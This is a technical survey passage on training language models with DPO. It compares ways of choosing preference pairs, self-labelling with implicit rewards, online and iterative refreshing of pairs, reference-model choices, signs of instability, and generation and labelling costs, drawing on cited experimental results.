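Best-against-worst pairs beat the static pairs on both benchmarks and both datasets. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 7-point lead on Anthropic's prompts is fairly convincing but the 4-point lead on WebGPT's is not. Pairing the best response with a random one raised win rates but lowered MT-Bench scores. Khaki and colleagues suggest that the random response was sometimes nearly as good as the best one.

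The threshold rule supplied about three times as many pairs as there were Anthropic prompts, so its model trained for more steps. Khaki and colleagues report that the rule still led on MT-Bench when they cut its number of pairs to match the other rules. The threshold needs tuning. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the win rate on Anthropic's prompts to 79.7%, but on WebGPT, with a reward model trained on more data, the same change cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Score gaps also differ between reward models. At 0.85, the reward model trained on more data kept 33,755 WebGPT pairs, while the one trained only on WebGPT kept 11,458. Keeping a fixed share of pairs would probably transfer better between reward models than requiring a fixed score gap.

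The chosen and rejected responses do not always need to be far apart in quality. In Matrenok and colleagues' Magpie-Air results, pairing two random responses worked slightly better than pairing the best and worst of six, and Pan and colleagues found little benefit from widening the gap alone.

### When more samples make the pairs worse

Drawing more samples makes the best response better and the worst response worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples, $N$, from 5 to 200 for four Llama and Mistral models, pairing the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. Length-controlled win rates fluctuated or fell, with a clear decline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

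To find out which end of the range was responsible, they treated the 200 scores for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ ($\sigma$ here is not the logistic function). They took the responses with the lowest and highest scores and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They then trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, from each of four starting models, for a total of 84 runs.

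Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct this gave 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%, so the gap can also be too small. The highest-against-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may have faults that the policy's responses rarely have, so learning to avoid them would do little to improve ordinary answers.

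Their practical rule is to choose the best of all $N$ responses and reject the worst of a random five. In a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, although they describe it as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. The expected minimum reaches $\mu-2\sigma$ at about 27 samples. The rule's success therefore suggests that a moderately bad response is good enough to use as the rejected one, and that its exact position matters less than avoiding the extreme.

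With this rule, win rates rose as $N$ grew from 5 to 200, except for a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The returns diminish quickly. The expected best response is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with 5 samples, 2.5 with 100 and 2.7 with 200. At 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest from the same number of samples. Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2% for DPO with the same model and five samples. The two groups' training runs may differ in other ways, but using 80 times as many samples appears to have improved the result very little.

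When a verifier labels the answers, a prompt yields a preference pair only if the policy samples both a right and a wrong answer, and extra samples make this more likely. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, $N$ samples yield a pair with probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. At $p=0.1$, five samples yield a pair 41% of the time and sixteen do so 81% of the time. Extra samples therefore bring harder problems into the dataset, which best-against-worst selection in chat doesn't do.

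### What each labeller needs and how it errs

| Labeller | What it needs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Annotators for every new pair | Disagreement, and a preference for longer answers |
| Reward model | A network trained on preference pairs | Mistakes on unfamiliar text, so accuracy can fall as the policy changes |
| Language-model judge | A capable model and a grading prompt | Bias towards length or position; tied scores on a coarse scale |
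| Verifier | A known correct answer | Accepts lucky guesses; may reject right answers in an unexpected format |
| Implicit reward | A DPO-trained model and its reference model | Strong length bias; repeats errors from the first DPO run |

A developer who has a static dataset but no verifier can get a labeller by training a reward model on the static pairs, or by running DPO on them and using the resulting model's implicit reward.

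### Training the reward model on the static pairs

Building a labeller this way takes three steps:

1. Hold out some of the static pairs and train a reward model on the rest.
2. Check how often it agrees with the held-out labels.
3. Use it to score the new samples, and have a person or a strong judge check a few hundred of the resulting pairs.

The last step matters because agreement on held-out static pairs doesn't guarantee good judgement of the policy's own responses.

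The WebGPT runs by Khaki and colleagues test this approach. The static run and the run on new samples used the same human judgements and the same number of pairs. Replacing the human-labelled responses with the model's best and worst raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.2%. The gain is uncertain, but a reward model trained on the static pairs did at least make the new samples usable. Any systematic mistake in the static labels will pass through the reward model into the new ones, so the static labels are still worth auditing.

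### Using the policy's own implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can score its own responses. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this DICE. DICE starts from a model trained with DPO on static pairs and needs the reference model from that training, which developers don't always publish.

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the DPO-trained model.
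2. Score each response by its implicit reward minus a length penalty, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is here the length in characters.
3. Choose $\alpha$ so that the chosen and rejected responses differ in length as little as possible on average.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest.
5. Mix these pairs with some of the original static pairs, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay.
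6. Run DPO again, with the current model as both the starting policy and the new reference.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on its own scores. An idealised calculation helps explain it. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy after the first DPO run. If the new labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the uncorrected implicit reward, and DPO finds the exact optimum, the next policy is

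$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{\hat r/\beta}\;=\;\frac{\pi_1^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Suppose the first run raised the total probability of good answers from 10% to 20%. The second raises it to 36%, which is what the first run would have reached with half the $\beta$. The new labels push the policy further in the direction it has already moved, which also amplifies any mistakes, and they add no information about what people prefer.

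Chen and colleagues tested DICE on two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The figures in the table are length-controlled win rates after one and two rounds. Self-judging means prompting the policy to grade its own responses from 0 to 5.

| Further training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Static pairs, new reference each round | 13.4 / 4.6 | 22.3 / 22.5 |
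| Self-judging | 15.4 / 14.1 | 20.3 / 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 / 20.7 | 25.1 / 27.6 |

DICE did best with both models, but the researchers chose $\beta$ for every method using AlpacaEval 2 itself, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic. They found no improvement beyond three rounds.

Most of the benefit for Zephyr depended on the length correction. With uncorrected implicit rewards, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The correction reduced that gap to 21 characters. Without the correction or replay, one round reached 13.3%, about the same as further training on static pairs. The correction alone raised that to 18.9%. Doubling the length penalty lowered it to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

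Replay made much less difference in the first round. With the length correction in place, using static pairs for half the data raised Zephyr's score from 18.9% to 19.0%. Chen and colleagues tried static shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and 50% gave the best result over two rounds. They include static pairs to stop the model from drifting towards its own mistaken preferences, a risk that grows with each round of self-labelling.

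The DICE paper also compares three labellers on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. This comparison probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from DICE's training data, where the length-corrected implicit reward had already selected them as the best and worst of 16 responses. For the other two models, the same pairs might have been close calls. A fairer test would use random pairs of responses and, ideally, human labels.

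### When a separate reward model helps

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses when RLHF with a separate reward model should beat DPO. It assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and measures success by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Which method does better then depends on which models, if any, are "misspecified", meaning that no setting of their weights gives the right answer.

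| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best policy? | Which does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or they tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or they tie |
| No | No | They tie if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

In one of their constructed cases, the policy is too limited to favour both of two good responses, each with a reward of 1, over a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. The policy's only restriction is that the bad response's log-ratio to the reference, up to a shared constant, must be the average of the two good responses' log-ratios. Raising one good response's log-ratio relative to the bad one's therefore lowers the other's by the same amount.

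The table shows three policies that satisfy this restriction, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | Good 1 | Good 2 | Bad | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's solution | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Favours one good response | 87% | 2% | 12% | 0.82 |
| RLHF's solution | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | 0.89 |

DPO stays at the starting point no matter how large the reward difference is. Favouring the first good response improves the predictions for its comparisons with the bad response, but worsens the predictions for the second good response's comparisons with the bad one by the same amount. It also worsens the prediction for comparisons between the two good responses, because each should win half the time. RLHF scores policies by their expected reward, so it can give up one good response to avoid the bad one.

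The pairs in this example are sampled once from the reference model and labelled perfectly, so a better reward model wouldn't help DPO. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a bounded version of the example, sampling from the evolving policy with a specially designed sampler doesn't help either. If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, the reward model gives all three responses the same score and RLHF learns nothing, while DPO, with an unrestricted policy, finds the best solution.

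Using a reward model only to label DPO pairs doesn't automatically give DPO the theoretical advantage of RLHF, because DPO inherits the reward model's errors and is still subject to any limits the policy has.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a separate reward model can learn from fewer comparisons. A reward might depend on only a few features of a response, but DPO has to learn how each token changes the chance of a good ending, which also depends on the reference model. In their example with two-token responses, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to find a few relevant features, and ordinary reward-model training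 doesn't use one.

Their experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large also support this. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs from a safety dataset, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' comparison, where the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than a reward model trained on the same data. The two studies used different model sizes and data, and Chen's choice of test pairs favoured the implicit reward. With only a few thousand static pairs, the explicit reward model looks like the better first choice.

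### One-off sampling in released models

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used responses from a pool of other models and from its own fine-tuned model, so its recipe is closer to mixing than to pure one-off sampling. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt. The developers chose the response with the highest average rating and rejected a random lower-rated one. Adding the model's own responses improved average results over using other models' responses alone.

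*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese open-model project, describes the purer form. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from each fine-tuned model and had a judge grade most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Whole-number grades produce many ties, so they picked one of the top-scoring responses at random and up to two of the lowest-scoring. For safety prompts, they used a separate judging prompt and required the best response to score above 3 and at least one point more than the worst. The minimum score stops DPO from promoting a bad response just because it was the best of the four.

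The same procedure works for agents, which take a series of actions instead of writing one response. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful trajectories, complete records of an agent's reasoning, searches and results. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a language-model judge scored the attempts. They paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total after they removed ties.

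DPO improved the fine-tuned model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain, from 47.6% to 51.5% on GAIA, amounts to four of the 103 text-only questions, so the consistent improvement is better evidence than any single result. The comparison is with the model before DPO, so it doesn't show whether another model's trajectories would have worked as well. WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 5.2 points higher than OffSeeker on the Chinese version of the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, but lower on three of the other five benchmarks.

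## Refreshing the pairs during training

As the policy trains, its responses become less like those in pairs sampled from the starting model. The policy may stop making the mistakes in the rejected responses and start making others that no pair contains. Developers can refresh the pairs by sampling new responses from updated versions of the policy and labelling them.

### The training loop

Iterative, semi-online and online DPO share one loop, in which $s$ is the number of training steps between refreshes:

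1. Copy the policy's current weights into the generator, the copy of the model that writes responses.
2. Sample responses to the prompts for the next $s$ steps.
3. Label the responses and form pairs, as in one-off sampling.
4. Take $s$ steps with the DPO loss.
5. Leave the reference model frozen, or copy the policy's current weights into it too.
6. Return to step 1.

In iterative DPO, the refresh interval $s$ covers at least one full pass through the prompts, so a run has only a few rounds. With 60,000 prompts and 128 per step, one pass takes 469 steps. Semi-online DPO refreshes more often, and online DPO refreshes at every step.

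*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO in which a reward model trained on the static pairs does the labelling. The paper reports that this method consistently achieved higher win rates against the starting model than ordinary DPO did.

Guo and colleagues introduced the fully online form in February 2024 as online AI feedback (OAIF). It also works with preference losses other than DPO's, including IPO and SLiC. In their human evaluations on several tasks, OAIF beat both RLHF and training on static pairs, although the static pairs also had a different labeller.

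*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a language-model judge to score responses instead of choosing between them, then used the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's samples. The judge's scores agreed with people more often than its choices did, and the trained models beat those trained with OAIF. Because the method also changed the loss, this result doesn't show that scores would improve DPO.

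### How often to refresh: the maths results

Lanchantin and colleagues tested $s$ most directly, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different refresh intervals. Their "offline" baseline samples from the model only once, so the gap between it and the other runs measures the benefit of refreshing the pairs, not of replacing another model's text.

The maths problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection with known answers, and a verifier labelled the samples. The table gives accuracy on three test sets.

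| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| One-off DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Sampling only once gained 6.3 of the 11.3 points that online DPO gained on Math500, and refreshing every 100 steps was enough to gain the rest. The refreshed runs differ too little to rank, since the standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.3 points. Those errors come from generating 50 answers to each problem, not from repeated training runs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

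GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning method that learns from scores directly. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then raises the probability of above-average responses and lowers that of below-average ones, in proportion to the difference. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.

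DPO did as well as GRPO in these tests while training on only two responses per prompt. Pairing every correct answer in the group with every incorrect one made no substantial difference to DPO's results. Combining the DPO and GRPO losses didn't help either. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with $s=1$ because the theory for using it on older samples is unclear. Their experiments therefore don't show how well GRPO would work with less frequent refreshing.

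### The chat results and a labelling problem

For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and trained for 1,500 steps with a reward model as labeller. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The headings of the two middle columns in the paper's table of chat results appear to be swapped. The scores GPT-4o gave the starting model and the online DPO model match those in a later table only if the headings are switched. The error margins, which are formatted differently for the two benchmarks, also support this correction. The online model's AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as judge is therefore 62.8%, and the 60.1% printed under that heading is an Arena-Hard score. The table below uses the corrected headings.

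| Training | AlpacaEval: GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval: GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| One-off DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

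The correction barely affects the conclusion. The paper reports that online DPO's scores, averaged over the judges, were 56.6% higher than one-off DPO's on AlpacaEval and 45.6% higher on Arena-Hard. With the columns swapped, these relative increases are about 58% and 44%.

Semi-online DPO came close to online DPO in every column except Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, where refreshing every 10 steps scored 7.4 points lower than refreshing at every step. GRPO scored highest in that column but below online DPO in the other three, so the choice of judge affects the ranking.

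### What happens to the other task

Online training on one task can damage performance on another. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the model's Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after online DPO on chat alone. They also trained on chat and maths in sequence and together. GPT-4o scored the chat responses.

| Online DPO on | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
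| Maths | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat last erased the maths gains, while training on maths last kept most of them and also improved the chat scores. The researchers suggest that the chat scores improved because the chat benchmarks include maths and coding prompts. The high AlpacaEval score for maths followed by chat may be partly due to the much larger set of chat prompts in that run. For a developer who needs both abilities, training on both tasks together is the safest of these options.

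### Why later pairs carry more information

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain theoretically why refreshing helps. As the policy improves, it samples good responses more often, so the next pairs provide more information about them and improve the policy further.

Their main proof makes strong assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labeller's preferences are the ones the policy should learn.
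- Fixed features describe each response, and the policy equals the starting model reweighted by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ holds the features and $\theta$ the adjustable weights. The best policy has this form too.
- The best policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
- Each round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on its own batch, with the starting model as a frozen reference.

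A real network changes its features as it trains and never reaches the exact minimum.

Coverage here is the smallest number $C$ for which the features vary at most $C$ times as much under the best policy as under the policy that generates the data. A large $C$ therefore means poor coverage. If each batch is large enough relative to the initial $C$, the error shrinks by a constant factor every round, down to a floor set by the batch size.

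To bring the error in $\theta$ down to $\varepsilon$, the number of labelled pairs needed grows roughly as follows:

$$n_{\text{one-off}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{refreshed}}\approx\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}$$

Here $R$ limits how far the best policy's weights can be from the starting point. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expressions give 1,000,000 and about 39,000. Both expressions omit constants and some smaller terms, and the one-off figure describes the worst case, so only the difference in scale is meaningful.

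To see the mechanism in a smaller example, suppose a prompt has one good response and one bad one. The starting model writes the good response 1% of the time, and the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ would write it 50% of the time, which implies that the labeller prefers the good response in 61% of comparisons. A pair is informative only if it contains one response of each kind. Each round below uses 10,000 new pairs, and we assume that every estimate of the log-odds is one standard error below the true value.

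| Data | Good responses sampled | $C$ | Informative pairs | Good responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1% | 25 | 198 | 19% |
| Round 2 | 19% | 1.6 | 3,060 | 41% |
| Round 3 | 41% | 1.0 | 4,830 | 43% |
| One-off, 30,000 pairs | 1% | 25 | 594 | 30% |

The refreshed runs and the one-off run use the same number of labels, but the refreshed pairs are informative far more often. Most of the benefit comes from the first refresh. After that, coverage is good and the batch size limits the result.

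Refreshing still depends on the starting model sometimes producing a good response. If it did so once in 100,000 samples, a batch of 10,000 pairs would contain an average of 0.2 informative pairs, and the second round would be no better than the first. Static datasets of solutions to hard problems are still useful in such cases. Kim and colleagues also prove that training can avoid this dependence on the starting model's coverage if half the data come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover the features evenly. Two rounds are then enough. Designing that distribution requires known features and a calculation for every prompt, so the method isn't yet practical for language models.

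Their experiments support the general prediction. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts, three rounds of refreshed pairs gave length-controlled win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. Three passes over pairs from the starting model gave 41.3%. The 4.1-point advantage is much smaller than the one in Lanchantin's chat runs, which refreshed far more often. The refreshed runs also used three times as many labelled pairs, so some of the gain could come from the extra labels.

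### Refreshing with a fixed number of labels

Xu and colleagues kept the number of labelled pairs the same and varied the number of times they collected new ones. Their method, BPO, also copies the generator into the reference model at each refresh. They trained Gemma-2B with 10,000 prompts per task. A reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the final outputs against reference texts. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

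| Task | One-off DPO | BPO, two collections | Online DPO, frozen reference | Online BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 72.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 89.5 |
| Helpfulness | 82.2 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| Harmlessness | 77.5 | – | 96.9 | 97.7 |

One refresh halfway through training added 7 to 8 points, and online DPO with a frozen reference did no better on summarisation. This matters most for developers who use human annotators, since they can organise two rounds of labelling much more easily than hundreds. The runs with one refresh also updated the reference model, so the table doesn't show how much a refresh would help if the reference stayed frozen.

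### Freezing or updating the reference model

Xu and colleagues argue that the reference should be the model that generated the pairs, because the labels describe responses near that model. To check whether their method, BPO, did better only because its reference was a better model, they gave online DPO a fixed reference that BPO had already trained to convergence. Online DPO still did worse than BPO.

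Kim and colleagues advise against updating the reference, because repeated rounds compound the change. If each round reached its exact optimum, $K$ rounds with an updated reference would give

$$\pi_K\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{K r/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward. With a frozen reference, the exponent stays at $r/\beta$ however many rounds there are. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, the labeller prefers one in 60% of comparisons, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A frozen reference takes the preferred response to 69% and keeps it there. An updated one takes it to 98% after five rounds, although the labeller's preference is only slight.

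When developers update the reference at every step, it is identical to the policy each time they compute the loss, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of ½. DPO no longer reduces the weight of pairs that the policy already orders correctly, and the loss no longer keeps the policy near the starting model.

These two positions are easier to reconcile because the two groups measure different things. BPO's win rates come from the reward model that labelled its training data, so they favour a policy that fits that model's preferences as closely as possible. Kim's objection is that such a policy no longer has the distribution that is optimal under the original KL-penalised objective. Kim's experimental evidence of harm is weak. REBEL, a related method that updates its reference, fell from 43.8% in its third round to 42.9% in its fifth, which is within sampling error.

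Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model for maths and froze it for chat. This is a reasonable starting point, because the maths runs were more stable with an updated reference, and it is safer to optimise hard against a verifier, as in maths, than against a reward model, as in chat.

### When the policy outgrows its labeller

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model trained on early responses judges later ones. They used tasks where a program could calculate the true reward, such as using as many words as possible from a list of 30. They trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs, then kept it fixed while it labelled a policy's samples throughout training. The reward model's accuracy generally fell as the policy changed, and at some points reached about 50%, no better than guessing.

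Sampling with the fixed reward model still beat DPO on the same 50,000 pairs in all four tasks, so falling accuracy limited the gains without eliminating them. The remedy in D2PO is to keep updating the reward model:

1. Sample pairs from the current policy, label them with the reward model and train the policy on them.
2. At intervals, select a small number of recent pairs, either at random or because their two scores are closest.
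3. Send those pairs to people or another trusted labeller.
4. Use the new labels to update both the reward model and the policy, then continue.

In the word-list task, D2PO needed 100 trusted labels to reach a reward that required 300 when the policy trained on trusted labels alone. The updated reward model also stayed more accurate than the original on the new samples, so harder comparisons alone don't explain the original's decline in accuracy. On arithmetic expressions, it was unclear whether D2PO saved labels.

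The chat evidence is mixed. D2PO raised the training reward faster with Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, but its AlpacaEval results varied with the source of the labels. When GPT-4 supplied them, D2PO scored 8.3% and online DPO on trusted labels alone scored 6.4%. When a strong reward model supplied them, D2PO scored 6.3% and online DPO scored 10.4%.

Labelling pairs with the policy's own implicit reward was riskier. It failed to converge on two of the four synthetic tasks, probably because the policy's labelling mistakes fed back into the labeller. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weak model to label pairs for a stronger one, also warns that its method may do poorly online unless the reward model keeps up with the policy.

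Developers can detect this problem by sending a few dozen current pairs to a trusted labeller at regular intervals.

### Signs of instability and what to change

Online runs can fail without the training loss making it obvious, and response length is one of the easiest signs to monitor. In Lanchantin's maths runs, responses became extremely short when the reference model was frozen, and validation rewards fell too. Faster training made this collapse more likely. The model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct early in training, so the pairs favoured brevity at first. Updating the reference model prevented the collapse, and stable runs gradually produced longer answers.

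In the chat runs, responses grew longer instead, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts. This avoids selecting the most verbose one but doesn't stop responses from getting longer during training. A length penalty in the loss or a reward model less biased towards length would address the cause, but they didn't test either.

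Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and a fall in entropy is a sign that the policy's samples are becoming too similar. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. Entropy fell sharply in all the refreshed maths runs, whether they used DPO or GRPO, and fell less in chat. The one-off run showed no fall, but its samples came from the unchanged starting model, so the measurement couldn't have detected one. Low entropy also makes it more likely that all of a prompt's answers are right or all are wrong, which leaves no pair to train on. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably solve the problem.

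DPO runs also diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus epsilon, so a steady gradient $g$ produces a step of roughly

$$\text{learning rate}\times\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99% of a full step. With the $10^{-4}$ used for maths, the same gradient produces only 1%, while a gradient of $10^{-3}$ produces 91%. The larger $\epsilon$ therefore suppresses updates that are mostly noise. It also slows training, which a higher learning rate can offset.

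Refreshing too rarely can also cause problems. An interval of 100 steps worked for maths but was too unstable for chat, where it meant about three passes through the 1,000 prompts. The chat runs also used a smaller $\beta$ (0.01 instead of 0.1), which may have contributed to the instability.

Updating the reference doesn't always stabilise training either. BPO's online runs deteriorated early when Xu and colleagues trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference didn't help. Training five adapters and merging them helped BPO and also improved online DPO with a frozen reference.

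## Counting generation and labelling costs

Each method's cost depends on how many responses a model generates, how many tokens it reads and writes, how often a labeller is called, how much training follows, and how long hardware sits idle. Writing tokens costs more than reading them because a model can process a whole prompt at once but writes one token at a time. *OPPO* (2025) reports that generation used less than 40% of the GPUs' capacity, while scoring and training used more.

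### The same 10,000 prompts for every method

We calculated the figures in the table rather than measuring them. We assumed 200-token prompts, 300-token responses, a 100-token rewriting instruction, a reward model that scores one response per call, and one usable pair per prompt. Token counts are in millions.

| Method | Responses generated | Tokens written | Tokens read to generate | Labeller calls | Tokens read to label |
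|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 20,000 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off sampling, five responses | 50,000 | 15 | 10 | 50,000 | 25 |
| Online DPO, two responses | 20,000 | 6 | 4 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Online DPO, five responses | 50,000 | 15 | 10 | 50,000 | 25 |

Training takes about the same amount of compute in every row. One pass through the pairs sends 10 million tokens through the policy and another 10 million through the reference model. Weighting does not require another pass.

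With five responses per prompt, online DPO generates and labels as much text in a single training run as one-off sampling. It takes longer because the work has to happen in order, and each new run needs new pairs because the old ones can't be reused. A search over nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, like the one by Matrenok and colleagues, would need 50,000 responses with one-off sampling but 450,000 with online DPO.

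### Measured running times

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that plain DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 4 hours 20 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about 17 GPU-hours.

Selecting static pairs before training also takes time. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes scoring every pair and training on only a tenth of them. The whole process took 83 minutes, about a third less than the 126 minutes DPO took on all the data. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training took about 13 of those 83 minutes and selection took the other 70.

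Sampling responses from the model makes training much slower. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four H100 GPUs and found that online GRPO took over 12 times as long as GRPO on stored pairs. Both versions trained on two responses per prompt, as DPO does, so the ratio for DPO is probably similar. The online runs sampled eight responses to each of 12,288 prompts and discarded about 18% of the resulting pairs because their scores were too close. They therefore generated nearly ten responses for every pair used in training.

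The 12-fold difference leaves out the resources used to create the stored pairs, which Meng and colleagues had already sampled from the same starting model. It is a good guide for someone who already has a dataset, but it exaggerates how much one-off sampling saves compared with online training.

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to train on stored pairs that takes less compute than online training. They copy the policy's weights into the reference model just before each policy update and limit each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5. With DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 24.8%, close to online DPO's 25.0%. The GRPO version took about twice as long as ordinary training on stored pairs, but less than a sixth as long as online training. Results still depended on which model the responses came from. For Gemma-2-27B, the method matched online DPO with responses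 from Gemma-2-9B but fell 10 points short with responses from Llama-3-8B.

### The proof that sampling needs three responses per pair

Zhang and colleagues claim that paraphrasing maths pairs is about four times as fast as sampling them. They start with a lower bound on the number of responses that sampling needs. Suppose there are $N$ prompts and the policy solves prompt $j$ with probability $p_j$.

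1. In each round, the policy writes one response to every prompt that still lacks either a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. After $s$ rounds, prompt $j$ is still unfinished if all its answers were correct or all were wrong. The probability of this is $p_j^s+(1-p_j)^s$.
3. The expected number of responses over $S$ rounds is therefore

$$T=N+\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[p_j^s+(1-p_j)^s\big]$$

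4. Adding up the powers of $p_j$ and $1-p_j$ gives

$$T=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1-p_j^S}{1-p_j}+\frac{1-(1-p_j)^S}{p_j}\right]-N$$

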